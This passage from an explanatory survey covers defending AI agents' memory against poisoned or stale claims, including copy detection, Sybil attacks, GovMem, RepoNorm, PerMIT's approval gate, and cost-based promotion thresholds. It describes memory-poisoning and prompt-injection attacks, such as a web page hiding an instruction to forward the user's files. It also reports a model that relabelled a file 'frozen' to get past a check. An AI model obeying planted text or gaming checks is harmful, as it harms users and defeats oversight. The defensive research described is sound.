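Discounting copies helped more than any other single change. A vote among the ten most-copied shops got only 58% of the books right, so being widely repeated was no sign of quality. In a separate simulation with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a simple vote, because copies that agreed appeared accurate.

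Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate deception against 25 honest sources, only five of which were independent. When every false source copied the same original exactly, even 1,000 of them could not change one answer. When the copiers picked half of their other entries at random to look independent, six were enough. Four were enough when the original was wrong only about the target and the copiers took 80% of its entries, though changing five answers this way took more than 700. Detection therefore works much better against wholesale falsification than against someone who wants to change one fact, such as a refund period.

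The method also needs many overlapping entries. Of about 385,000 possible pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because there are few shared mistakes to find. Ten comparison sites that copy the shop's help page will look like ten careful sources as long as the page is right, but all ten will be wrong when the shop changes its terms.

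### One party posing as many

Copy detection tries to identify which sources in a list are related, but an attacker can also add sources to the list. Douceur (2002) studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store data for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile, but this protection fails if machines that appear separate all belong to the same person.

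Douceur distinguishes an entity, an actual participant, from an identity, which is all that other participants can see of that entity. Without a trusted authority to match identities to entities, participants can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. They might each have to answer within a short time, store a large amount of unique data or solve a computing puzzle.

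He proves that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass such tests as ten participants. If the tests do not all take place at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources for an unlimited number of false identities.

Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for them, ten colluding members can admit as many invented members as they like. If honest members don't coordinate, even a single attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can create 100 false identities.

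Douceur concludes that a large open system needs some authority to certify identities. That authority may be indirect, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses, but a system that relies on it is vulnerable if the organisation changes its rules. Web pages are easier to multiply than computers. One person can register many domains, open many accounts and have a language model write each page in a different style, so different wording is not evidence of different authors. A planted document may also name institutions that agree with it, but this is not evidence of independent sources either, because its author can invent their agreement.

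Counting sources requires verifying their identities, but that is not enough. The universities and government bodies whose hacked pages carried fraudulent airline numbers were real, separate organisations, but one group of criminals had written the text on all the pages.

### Grouping an agent's evidence by origin

In a team of AI agents, the operator controls most of the chain and can record which observations have a common cause. Qi and colleagues built GovMem on this basis in June 2026. It reviews each memory that the agents propose to store, in four steps:

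1. It combines observations that make the same claim into one candidate, and keeps the record of each observation's source, prompt, originating event and environment.
2. It estimates effective support by grouping the observations. Those that share a prompt, a tool, an intermediate text or an originating event do not count as separate votes.
3. It searches for evidence against the claim and checks whether the observations cover the whole scope of what the agents propose to store.
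4. It verifies what remains and decides to promote the candidate, reject it or send it to a person.

Five agents that received the same prompt and read the same help page would thus contribute one observation.

The researchers first tested GovMem on synthetic cases that mixed true and false claims. Some of the true claims were independently supported and others were copied. The false claims were copied, stale, planted, out of scope or due to a common cause.

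| Policy | False-promotion rate | True claims promoted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 59.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Count distinct sources | 62.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 50.0% | 50% | 0% |
| GovMem | 4.0% | 96% | 15.1% |

Counting distinct sources did slightly worse than counting repetitions. It lost half of the true claims and still promoted many false ones, probably because observations with different source names can share a prompt or tool. GovMem's high score is less informative, since Qi and colleagues acknowledge generating the test cases around the signals it checks.

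The 120 labelled memories from the researchers' own project were a harder test. GovMem, which discounted dependent evidence, was the strictest policy in the earlier comparison on those memories. Its false-promotion rate was 3.2%, compared with 37.1% for a check of source and scope. But GovMem sent 69.2% of the candidates to a person and promoted 44.8% of the safe memories, while the source-and-scope check sent 4.2% to a person and promoted 98.5% of the safe ones. On the 35 memories that the researchers had set aside during development, one of GovMem's nine promotions was bad, a false-promotion rate of 11.1%. With so few cases, the plausible range is 0 to 37.5%.

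A much simpler rule did nearly as well as GovMem. It sends a person every candidate whose evidence is not independent and checks the others only for source and scope. It let through two bad memories where GovMem let through one (a false-promotion rate of 3.3%), but it promoted 59 good ones instead of 30 and needed 59 reviews instead of 83. Qi and colleagues say that their system, GovMem, does not beat this rule. GovMem's remaining advantage is a fuller record of why it made each decision.

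The simple rule works because dependent evidence was a strong warning sign in these records. In a subset of 83 candidates, 7 of the 46 with independent evidence were unsafe to promote, compared with 31 of the other 37. Part of this gap arises because reviewers could label a memory safe only if its support was independent or somebody had verified it, so an unverified true claim that rested on copies still counted as unsafe. The test therefore measures whether a policy avoids poorly supported memories, some of which may be true.

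The researchers then selected 133 candidates for close review from the records of two public coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Eleven had passed an automatic verification check, 72 were doubtful candidates that an earlier version of the policy had promoted, and 50 were borderline. After discussion, the reviewers rejected 114, marked 19 as needing further review, and found none safe to promote automatically.

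All 11 candidates that had passed the verification check were among those rejected. The apparent verification was mostly standard output from a testing program, warnings, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. The agent had run a test that did not examine the claim. The result shows that a policy can group its evidence correctly and still promote useless or misleading text. It does not show that agents never produce memories worth keeping, because the researchers had picked suspicious and high-impact cases.

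Human review was not a reliable standard either. Before discussion, two reviewers gave the same label to only 78 of the 133 candidates (58.6%). Based on how often each reviewer used each label, they would have agreed on roughly 48% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.208. Most disputes were about whether to reject a doubtful candidate or refer it for more review, and the reviewers never both wanted to promote the same candidate. They could recognise bad memories fairly reliably, but a policy that sends half or more of its candidates to people works only if those people can also settle the doubtful ones.

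### A cap on what corroboration can do

The odds calculation has no upper limit, so enough weak sources can make any claim look certain. If ten chains each have a 40% chance of error, multiplying those probabilities gives a combined chance of error of about 0.01%. That figure is reliable only if the chains are independent, which is hardest to check for obscure sources.

Raja takes two restrictions from hadith scholarship to prevent this. Agreement between independent chains can raise a claim's grade up to the "sound" tier but never above it. At least one of the agreeing chains must also reach a minimum grade by itself, so a claim supported only by weak chains stays weak however many there are. Anonymous emails about the refund period could therefore add to a report from a source with a record of accuracy, but could not replace one. However, the rule ignores real information when many unknown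 people independently report the same thing, such as receiving a refund on day 50. An operator can still treat such reports as a reason to investigate.

Hadith scholars also looked for the *madār*, a narrator through whom several apparently separate chains all pass, and treated one as a reason to doubt that the chains were independent. Raja's program similarly checks whether two chains share a narrator, a family of language models or an original source.

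In one test, the program compared matching sentences in the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and upgraded the claim in all 603 pairs. It also correctly withheld the upgrade in eight control cases, including one in which both chains used the same family of models. But Raja notes that people often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. The program therefore accepted many pairs as independent even though one sentence may have come from the other.

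A comparison of two physics textbooks with different authors and publishers was a better test of independence. It produced only 104 matches from 22,372 sentences, all of which led to an upgrade. Genuine corroboration may therefore be scarce even when two books cover the same subject, and a system that requires it will leave many true claims at a low grade. Raja also assigned the weak chains' low grades artificially, so the tests show that the program follows the rule, but not that upgraded claims are more often true. Checking narrators also cannot catch a widespread mistake that two separate authors repeat.

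### Deciding whether two sources are independent

None of these methods is enough alone, but they suggest an order in which to examine two sources that support the same claim.

1. **Trace each one to the earliest record of the claim.** If both lead to the same record, count them once.
2. **Find out who controls them.** Use a verified account, contract or domain registration, never the name in the text. If one party controls both, or could have altered both, count them once.
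3. **Check how the system found them.** Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, proposes that items which share a search query, a hypothesis, a source or a line of derivation should not count as independent corroboration. An agent that already suspects a change and searches for "60-day refund" will mostly find pages that mention 60 days. Beránek has not built or tested the design, and it cannot detect links that nobody recorded.
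4. **Compare their mistakes.** A shared wrong date, misspelling or broken link suggests copying, even if the rest of the wording differs.
5. **Look for a common cause of error.** Two people who have never been in contact may both have relied on the same outdated page.
6. **If the answer is still unknown, count them once.** All seven memories of unknown origin in the subset that Qi and colleagues examined were unsafe to promote.

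Suppose the refund agent has collected five items that give the refund period as 60 days. Only the shop's management can set the period, so these items can only be evidence that management has announced a change.

| Item | What the records show | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the public mailbox | Unverified sender; start date given as 31 June | A |
| The agent's own note | Summarises the email | A |
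| Discount website | Also gives 31 June, a date that does not exist | A |
| Answer from a second language model | Based on the discount website | A |
| Reply from the head of customer service | Looked up management's announcement | B |

Treating all five statements as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, would raise the belief from 10% to 99%. Treating them as two independent groups with the same ratio raises it to 64%. But the head of customer service deserves a higher ratio. If she would confirm a real change 95% of the time and an invented one 1% of the time, her ratio is 95, and her reply alone raises the belief from 10% to 91%. Group A then raises it to 98%. But if the agent asks how she knows and she says she read about it in the email, her reply belongs in group A, and the belief drops to 31%.

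Evidence against the change should also be counted by independent source. Suppose five of the shop's help pages still give 30 days, and one web team updates them all together. On the day after a real change, there might be a 70% chance that the team had not updated them yet. If nothing had changed, they would certainly still give 30 days. Together the pages have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers the belief in the change only from 98% to 97%. An agent that counted them as five independent pieces of evidence would multiply by 0.7 five times and end up at 88%, which could make it refuse a genuine update.

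## Approving a claim: requirements for facts and rules, and who confirms them

After counting its independent sources, the refund agent estimates a probability of about 97% that management has announced a 60-day period. The rule to store is still unclear, because the announcement may cover only some orders or take effect next month. Someone has to check those details and decide whether the claim becomes authoritative.

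### What a rule needs beyond a fact

A reviewer who approves a fact, such as the date a parcel arrived, only has to judge whether it is true. For a rule, the reviewer also has to check the issuer's authority and the rule's scope, version and dates.

Wang and colleagues built a question-answering system for official documents. When a document enters the collection, a language model extracts its issuer, document number and dates, and people review the result. The software stores each detail in its own field and links each document to the one it replaces. When a question arrives, the system removes documents that are no longer in force or don't apply, then ranks the rest by relevance. If it only gave current documents extra weight in the ranking, an expired document with closely matching wording could still come first.

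Separate fields also make later changes easier to record. When a shop stores its winter terms, it can't know which document will replace them in spring. With a separate field, it only has to add a link to the new terms when they arrive. If it put a note in the text instead, it would have to re-index the old document, and a language model might overlook the note.

However, an error in a field can exclude the correct document. The system therefore excludes a document only when it is confident about the field, and otherwise adjusts the ranking. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time, and if there is still too little, it declines to answer.

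Citations do not replace these checks. The hosted service in the comparison scored zero on 15 of the 200 questions, and on seven of those it gave a wrong answer with citations to an average of 13 documents. For example, it gave the amount of an allowance for doctoral graduates in a district of Shenzhen as 80,000 yuan, when the rule gave 200,000. Wang and colleagues work for the vendor of the better-scoring system, but they have published the questions, answers and scores, so others can check them.

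### Rules inferred from practice

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects a software project's rules, or norms, so that coding agents can follow them. It stores each norm as a rule, its scope, the condition that activates it and any exception. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", it extracts the rule "use pytest", the scope "the tests folder" and the condition "when adding new tests". A candidate norm that required pytest for all existing tests would fail RepoNorm's check even if it quoted the sentence accurately, because the sentence covers only new tests.

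RepoNorm also infers norms from code. In Jinja, a library for generating web pages, it found two functions that return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. Its first candidate norm was that every function that reduces a list to a single value does this. Five functions fit this norm, but two others, which add up or join the items, did not, so RepoNorm narrowed the norm to functions that pick one item from a list. Two of the five supporting functions share the same underlying code, so it did not count them as independent support.

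Each candidate rule is accepted, rejected or sent for review. It is accepted only if the current code supports it, the checks are complete and no conflict remains unresolved. It is rejected only if there is evidence against the rule itself, and a rule with the wrong scope goes to review.

RepoNorm also labels each norm's strength as required, recommended or merely observed. This keeps a description of what people do from becoming an instruction. For example, if the refund agent sees that staff paid ten refunds after day 30, it has observed a practice, but staff may have been making exceptions to a 30-day rule.

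These strict checks left out many valid norms. In a sample of 300 accepted entries, 86% were correct in every field, but the accepted set fully covered only 35 of 160 reference norms (21.9%). When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the undecided candidates and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 52.5% and the share of correct entries fell to 75%. The set grew from 1,990 to 6,277 entries, which implies that only about 70% of the entries the model added were correct.

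Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the entries, so the reviewer and the grader could have made some of the same mistakes. Two people regraded 140 entries and agreed on 126. GPT-6 Astra's grade matched theirs on 90% of those.

Even with the smaller set of norms, a DeepSeek model met 49% of a project's requirements for tests, documentation and similar work, up from 34% without it.

### Rewriting a claim before promoting it

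A lesson from one project can be wrong in another because it depended on conditions that nobody recorded. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a platform for scientific agents that keeps one store for each project and another for the whole organisation. Every new claim starts in a project's store. It can reach the organisation's store only after the project ends and somebody rewrites the claim.

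The rewritten version states the project's settings as conditions of use, and must make sense to a reader who knows nothing about the project. It has seven required fields: the subject area, the statement, where it applies, why it holds, how to use it, the basis for confidence and the evidence. The platform checks that the project has finished and that nobody can still change the evidence. For claims that need human approval, it also checks that the text has no leftover project details, such as run numbers.

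Software promotes simple items automatically, including bibliography entries and well-documented dead ends. People decide whether to promote conclusions and methods, and the team estimates that this takes roughly 5 to 15 decisions a week. In an earlier type of design, a claim's scope was a guess made when an agent first wrote the claim. Under that design, 224 claims reached the organisation's level, and none had a complete record of its promotion.

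Rewriting can also introduce errors, since a clearer sentence may claim more than the evidence supports. Required fields don't prevent unsupported claims. When one of the platform's checks required a numerical threshold for a historical question, the model invented one. In another case, the software would not freeze a manuscript, and the model saved the file again with a "frozen" label. An approval status is therefore reliable only if the software computes it from records that the model can't edit. The IdeaHorizon Team reports no benchmark, so the accuracy of promoted claims is unknown.

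### Matching the evidence to the change

Beránek's design is for entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same person, company or object. When an agent proposes to merge two company records, the software works out which statements must be true for the merge to be valid. The agent cannot remove any of these statements, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a shared brand shows that two companies are connected, but not that they are the same legal entity.

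Applied to the refund rule, the list might look like this.

| Statement required | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Management issued the change | A signed policy file, or confirmation from someone who checked it |
| The change is in force today | The start and end dates in the file |
| It covers this order | The file's section on scope |
| It replaces the 30-day rule | A link to the earlier version, or an explicit repeal |

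The reply from the head of customer service supports the first statement but leaves the other three open.

Retrieved evidence starts in quarantine. After a basic check for conflicts, the agent may use it in its reasoning as "unverified". A separate assessment can then make it eligible as evidence for one statement. The model's confidence, a "verified" label written by a model, and repetition among unverified items are not enough to make it eligible. A proposed change goes ahead if every statement it relies on has eligible support and no conflict remains. It fails if eligible evidence contradicts one of those statements, and otherwise it waits. Immediately before making the change, the software checks that the evidence and the policy are still the ones it approved.

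An unverified document cannot approve or refute a change, but it can delay one by suggesting a conflict. An attacker could use such a document to hold back a genuine update. Unverified material can also influence the agent's reasoning, which a strict quarantine would prevent. Neither drawback has been measured.

### How PerMIT's gate works

PerMIT, a memory system by Jiang and colleagues, keeps unapproved text away from the model that makes decisions, plans the work, and calls tools. That model cannot read untrusted memory and receives only opaque handles, which are labels that stand for pieces of text without revealing them. A second model can search the untrusted memory but cannot call tools.

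Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that spans two sessions:

1. The user gives the agent a dentist's name and phone number, and the agent searches the web for the dentist. One page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to an attacker. The software stores every page as untrusted and tells the protected model only that the search has finished.
2. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to the user's sister. The protected model asks the second model to find the number and receives a handle. It would have received the same handle if the search had found nothing, so an attacker cannot use the handle to send a signal.
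3. The protected model calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and the handle.
4. The gate stops the call. It shows the reviewer the exact text behind the handle, its source and the user's request.
5. If the text is the hidden instruction, the reviewer rejects it and the agent sends nothing. If it is the phone number, the reviewer's approval creates a trusted copy and the tool sends exactly that text. The original stays untrusted.

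The agent can reuse the approved number in another email without asking again, but it needs a new approval to use the number with a different tool. A shop could make "change the refund rule" a separate tool, so that nobody could store "60 days" without approving that exact text.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Under the first theorem, Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool such as email is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool.

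The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs of the agent in which the user's typed input, the timing and the random choices are the same but the untrusted content differs. If the software displays the same information and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically. An attacker can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing something that appears in the display record.

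Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems for the single-user core in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The theorems hold for runs of any length and any agent strategy, provided the software labels sources correctly and displays text faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that each approval reflects what the user wants, which can fail when a model approves on the user's behalf.

As with any endorsement, "trusted" here means authorised, not true, so an agent that sends a wrong phone number the user approved violates neither theorem. An approval can also be reused and is not tied to a date, a purpose or the other details of an action. An approved 60-day refund period would remain authorised after a temporary offer ended, and two values that are harmless separately might be harmful together. Louck's single-use approvals avoid much of this problem but require more confirmations.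 For a rule, the value shown at the gate should include its scope and dates as well as the number.

### Models as gatekeepers

Jiang and colleagues tested different reviewers at the gate on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an email to steal private information. The table shows how often each reviewer rejected legitimate values, with a usefulness score from 0 to 100 in brackets. The score combines seven abilities and drops sharply if any one is weak.

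| Reviewer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who is always right | 0% (96) | 0% (91) | 0% (90) | 0% (86) |
| The agent's own model | 13% (90) | 9% (87) | 13% (89) | 14% (79) |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 17% (80) | 23% (77) | 26% (67) | 21% (73) |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 19% (77) | 8% (78) | 32% (50) | 13% (80) |

No attack succeeded with any of these reviewers. But even with a gate that approved everything, only 0 to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. The rest of the system stopped most attacks, so the reviewers' results are weak evidence of how well a model recognises planted text.

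The harm from wrong rejections is clearer. When Kimi was the agent, the larger Qwen reviewer cut the usefulness score from 90 to 50, although the same reviewer worked fairly well with GPT-5.4. An operator therefore needs to test a reviewer with the agent it will be used with.

### Sharing approvals

Checking every item alone takes a lot of work, so PerMIT also lets users share approvals. Each identity's approval of a given piece of text counts only once. Once *N* identities from sufficiently varied groups have approved the text for the same tool, and a waiting period has passed without a rejection, it becomes "community-confirmed". Other users can then use it with that tool without checking it themselves.

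A rejection freezes an item's promotion but does not delete the item. People can still use it after checking it themselves, and the first 31 eligible decisions from these people form a panel. A decision is eligible only if the person has no earlier recorded decision on that exact text, so people who approved it before the dispute don't judge it again.

The panel clears the item after 20 acceptances and removes it after 12 rejections. It can't deadlock, because 31 votes with fewer than 20 acceptances must include at least 12 rejections. A cleared item still needs *N* approvals before it is promoted. The panel has no deadline, and a disputed item that nobody needs eventually expires.

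To discourage false alarms, the system can suspend users' right to start disputes if their objections repeatedly fail. It never penalises users for their votes on a panel. People who publish items that panels remove can lose the right to publish.

### The limit on promoting poison

Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that a poisoned item becomes community-confirmed in a single attempt:

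(1 − *q*<sub>pre</sub>)<sup>*N* − *f*</sup> + P(at least *m* − *f*<sub>s</sub> of the *k* − *f*<sub>s</sub> honest panel members accept it).

The first term covers promotion without a dispute. The attacker controls *f* identities and can supply *f* approvals, so the other *N* − *f* must come from honest reviewers. Each honest reviewer detects the poison with probability at least *q*<sub>pre</sub>, and all of them must miss it.

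The second term covers an item that somebody has rejected. The panel has *k* members, of whom the attacker controls at most *f*<sub>s</sub>, and an item needs *m* acceptances to clear. The attacker therefore needs *m* − *f*<sub>s</sub> acceptances from honest members, who each detect the poison with probability at least *q*<sub>pan</sub>. The term is the binomial probability of getting that many.

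In the main example, *N* is 10, *f* is 2, *f*<sub>s</sub> is 1, *k* is 31, *m* is 20, and both detection rates are 60%. The first term is the probability that all eight honest reviewers miss the poison, which is 0.4<sup>8</sup>, or 0.066%. The second is the probability that at least 19 of the 30 honest panel members accept it, which is 0.830%. The limit is the sum, 0.896%.

The second term does not contain *N*, so requiring more approvals cannot bring the limit below the panel's own error. The table shows the formula's results for other values, assuming equal detection rates before and during a dispute.

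| Detection rate | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | Minimum set by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 7.2% | 0.90% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

At a detection rate of 60%, doubling *N* from 10 to 20 barely changes the limit. Raising the detection rate to 70% cuts the limit about 40-fold.

The formula assumes that each honest reviewer has at least the stated chance of detecting the poison, even after earlier reviewers have missed it. This is a demanding assumption, because text that has fooled eight people is probably harder to recognise than average. If one poisoned item in ten could fool every reviewer, at least 10% of poisoned items would get through at any value of *N*. Reviewers who use the same language model could all miss the same items. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated decisions increased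 both the promotion of poison and the removal of good items.

The limit applies to a single attempt. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.896% chance of succeeding, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on how often each identity can publish are therefore part of the protection.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion attempts, and no attack strategy they tried exceeded the limit. They set the reviewers' accuracy themselves, so the simulation tests the protocol and the mathematics but not real reviewers.

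They also simulated the workload of 120 users who shared 122 items. Sharing reduced the approvals required of each user by an average of 2.36, or 38%. Raising *N* from 3 to 14 added 0.64 approvals per user and reduced the limit 58-fold. This comparison assumes that reviewers detect poison 40% of the time before a dispute and 60% on a panel. At those rates, the formula gives a limit of about 61% at *N* = 3, where one honest mistake is enough, and about 1% at *N* = 14. The improvement is large mainly because *N* = 3 is a very weak starting point.

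### Communities of agents

In a test without human reviewers, communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents built shared knowledge while working on simulated customer-support tasks for a telecoms company. In each community, the same model wrote and reviewed the items. The researchers submitted 12 texts containing planted instructions, and none became community-confirmed.

Twelve failed attempts are not enough to show that the risk is low. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success, *p*, would be about 22%, found by solving (1 − *p*)<sup>12</sup> = 0.05. The test also counted only promotion, so it would have missed any individual agents that accepted a planted text before the community decided on it.

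A community of 12 was too small for the panel to reach 20 acceptances or 12 further rejections, so a disputed item stayed frozen. With 90 agents, the store held 45–64 items, compared with 7–12 with 24 agents, but the number of checks per agent was roughly the same or lower.

The table shows how new agents performed on 24 unseen tasks, each run twice, using knowledge from the communities of 90. Scores range from 0 to 1.

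| Model | No shared knowledge | Community-confirmed items | All shared items, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Pooled over all community sizes, the improvement from confirmed knowledge was statistically significant for Claude and Kimi. Unfiltered sharing scored higher for every model, probably because the filter held back useful items along with any bad ones. These tasks included no attacks, so the results show how much the filter lowers scores but not how much harm it prevents. Shared knowledge made no detectable difference in a similar test about banking, where the agents could already look up most of the answers in documents.

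### Choosing between a person, a model and a group

People often approve agent actions that they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 96 of 238 (40%) in the condition that relied on human approval, and 46% and 67% in two other conditions. Participants in the 67% condition had written permission policies beforehand, and only some actions led to a prompt, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy made them less careful.

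A 40% error rate matches the 60% detection rate in the main PerMIT example. At the 33% detection rate implied by the worst condition, the formula's upper limit rises from 0.9% to about 77%. Approving an action differs from judging a stored claim, and panel members might look more carefully at a disputed item. Still, the guarantee depends heavily on the detection rate, which an operator would have to measure.

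Adding more checks can also make each one less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500, where the reviewer gets used to clicking "approve" and may let a harmful action through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the action would do; some cases involved both.

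PerMIT's exact display helps with unclear prompts but not with reviewer fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Careful reviewers may also disagree, as the two in the GovMem study did on about two in five candidates.

| Reviewer | Cost | Known errors | Shared blind spots |
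|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Limited attention; decisions may wait in a queue | Approved 40 to 67% of overreaching actions | Fatigue, misleading summaries |
| One model | A model call for each decision | Rejected 8 to 32% of legitimate values in the main PerMIT tests; detection of planted text largely unmeasured | Every copy of the model can make the same mistake |
| A group | Many first checks, fewer later ones | Depends on the members' detection rate | Members who use the same model or rely on the same source |

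A model is a good choice for confirming routine facts if wrong rejections are easy to correct and the model sees the source as well as the claim. Jiang and colleagues did not search for planted text that could fool their model reviewers, so their low attack rates do not justify letting a model approve high-risk changes alone. A second model's review helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

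Group approval suits facts that many users can test, such as which setting fixes a fault on a phone. It needs enough users, verified identities and members who don't all depend on the same model. PerMIT also assumes that a shared item means the same thing in every user's situation, and leaves the publisher and reviewers to judge whether it does.

If an email says the refund period is 60 days, approval from any number of agents can't replace confirmation from the issuer of the refund rule. Software can check the signature, dates and version of a proposed change, and a model can compare it with the policy file and flag missing conditions. The person responsible for refund terms should then confirm the complete rule, including the orders it covers and the rule it replaces. Such changes are rare, so this person would see a few requests a year instead of hundreds a day.

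## Setting the threshold between stale and poisoned knowledge

The person responsible for refund terms can confirm a few changes a year, but an agent also picks up many smaller claims that nobody has time to check one by one. For these, the designer has to set a promotion threshold, which is the amount of evidence, number of approvals or waiting time that a claim needs before it becomes authoritative. Raising the threshold keeps out more planted claims but leaves the agent with more stale knowledge.

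### Forms of threshold

| Form | Example | Cost of raising it | How an attacker can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | A language model rates the support at 0.7 or more | Refuses true claims that score low | Write text that scores well |
| Number of sources | Three sources that do not copy one another | A longer wait for each change | Control something all three rely on |
| Number of approvals | Ten reviewers, as in PerMIT's main example | More work for reviewers | Fool reviewers who share a blind spot |
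| Waiting time | Seven days without an objection | Every true change arrives a week late | Plant a claim that nobody has reason to check |

If the threshold is a score, a true update that falls below it stays out until somebody finds better evidence, which may never happen. Requiring a minimum number of sources or approvals, or a waiting period, usually only delays a true update, provided that enough sources or reviewers exist.

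### The cost rule

Suppose the agent has to decide about a claim now, and *p* is the probability that the claim is poisoned. Accepting it causes an expected harm of *p* times the harm of accepting poison. Blocking it causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*) times the harm of refusing a true update. Let *ρ* be the first harm divided by the second. Blocking is then the better choice when *pρ* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

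*p* > 1 / (1 + *ρ*).

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) apply this rule to retrieved documents and credit it to Charles Elkan's work on classifiers for which some errors are worse than others.

| Harm ratio *ρ* | Block if the probability of poison exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Suppose accepting a forged 60-day refund period would cost the shop $6,000 before anyone noticed, and refusing a genuine one would cost $300 in complaints and lost customers. Accepting the forgery would cost 20 times as much, so the agent should block the claim if the probability that it is poisoned is above 4.8%. An agent that is 97% sure the claim is genuine should accept it, but should block it if accepting a forgery would do more than about 32 times as much harm as refusing a genuine claim.

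The ratio has to depend only on how the claim will be used. In Kumar and Sahaym's design, no field in a document can influence which threshold applies to it. Otherwise an attacker could label a forged refund notice as a minor correction so that it faces a weaker test.

As a third option, the agent can send the claim to a person. Let *a* be the burden of a review divided by the harm of refusing a true update. Review is the best choice when *p* lies between *a*/*ρ* and 1 − *a*. With *ρ* = 20 and *a* = 0.2, the agent accepts claims with *p* below 1%, blocks those above 80% and refers the rest. The refund claim, at 3%, now goes to a person.

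This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right and answers immediately. If a policy refers most candidates to the reviewer, as GovMem did with 69% of them, the agent is left with stale knowledge while those candidates wait for review.

The rule also works only if *p* is accurate for the claims that actually arrive. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on sets of documents of which 34% were planted, then used it on sets where the planted share ranged from 9% to 75%. If only that share changes, a score of 50% corresponds to an actual probability of about 16% when the share is 9%, and about 85% when it is 75%. A threshold that is right for one stream of documents will therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

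### A worked example: how many reports to require

The cost rule treats a refusal as final, but an agent can usually wait for more evidence. This example uses invented numbers to work out how many reports of the 60-day period the refund agent should require.

It makes these assumptions:

- When the shop really changes its terms, reports of the change arrive once every two days on average. The agent promotes the change after *n* reports, so the average delay is 2*n* days.
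- The reports come from *n* sources that the designer has named in advance. An attacker controls each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others.
- All the sources take their information from one shared upstream source, such as a data feed. The attacker controls it with probability 0.02, and can then make every report false.
- Each day of stale knowledge costs 1 unit, and a successful poisoning costs *H* units.
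- For every genuine change, there is one attempt to plant a false one.

The attack succeeds if the attacker controls either the shared source or all *n* named sources:

poisoning risk = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>.

The expected cost of one genuine change and one attack is 2*n* plus *H* times this risk.

| Reports required | Average delay | Poisoning risk | Expected cost if *H* = 200 | Expected cost if *H* = 2,000 |
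|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 11.8% | 25.6 | 238.0 |
| 2 | 4 days | 3.0% | **10.0** | 63.6 |
| 3 | 6 days | 2.1% | 10.2 | **48.0** |
| 5 | 10 days | 2.0% | 14.0 | 50.0 |

Requiring two reports is narrowly best when the harm from poisoning, *H*, is 200, and requiring three is best when it is 2,000. Going from *n* reports to *n* + 1 adds 2 units of delay and lowers the risk by 0.882 × 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>. The second report is therefore worth requiring once *H* exceeds about 23, the third once it exceeds 227 and the fourth once it exceeds 2,268. Because *H* must be ten times larger to justify each further report, a rough estimate of it is often good enough.

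The frequency of attacks matters as much as the harm they do. If there were ten attempts for every genuine change, assigning a harm of 200 to each poisoning would have the same effect as assigning 2,000 when there is one attempt per genuine change.

### Why the shared source sets the limit

The shared source keeps the risk at 2% or higher, however many reports the agent requires. With three reports and a poisoning cost of 2,000, it accounts for 40 of the 48 units of expected cost. PerMIT's limit on promoting poison has a similar floor, set by the error rate of its review panel. A designer who overlooked the shared source would calculate a risk of 0.1% for three reports, but the true risk is 21 times as high. For five reports, the true risk is about 2,000 times the calculated one.

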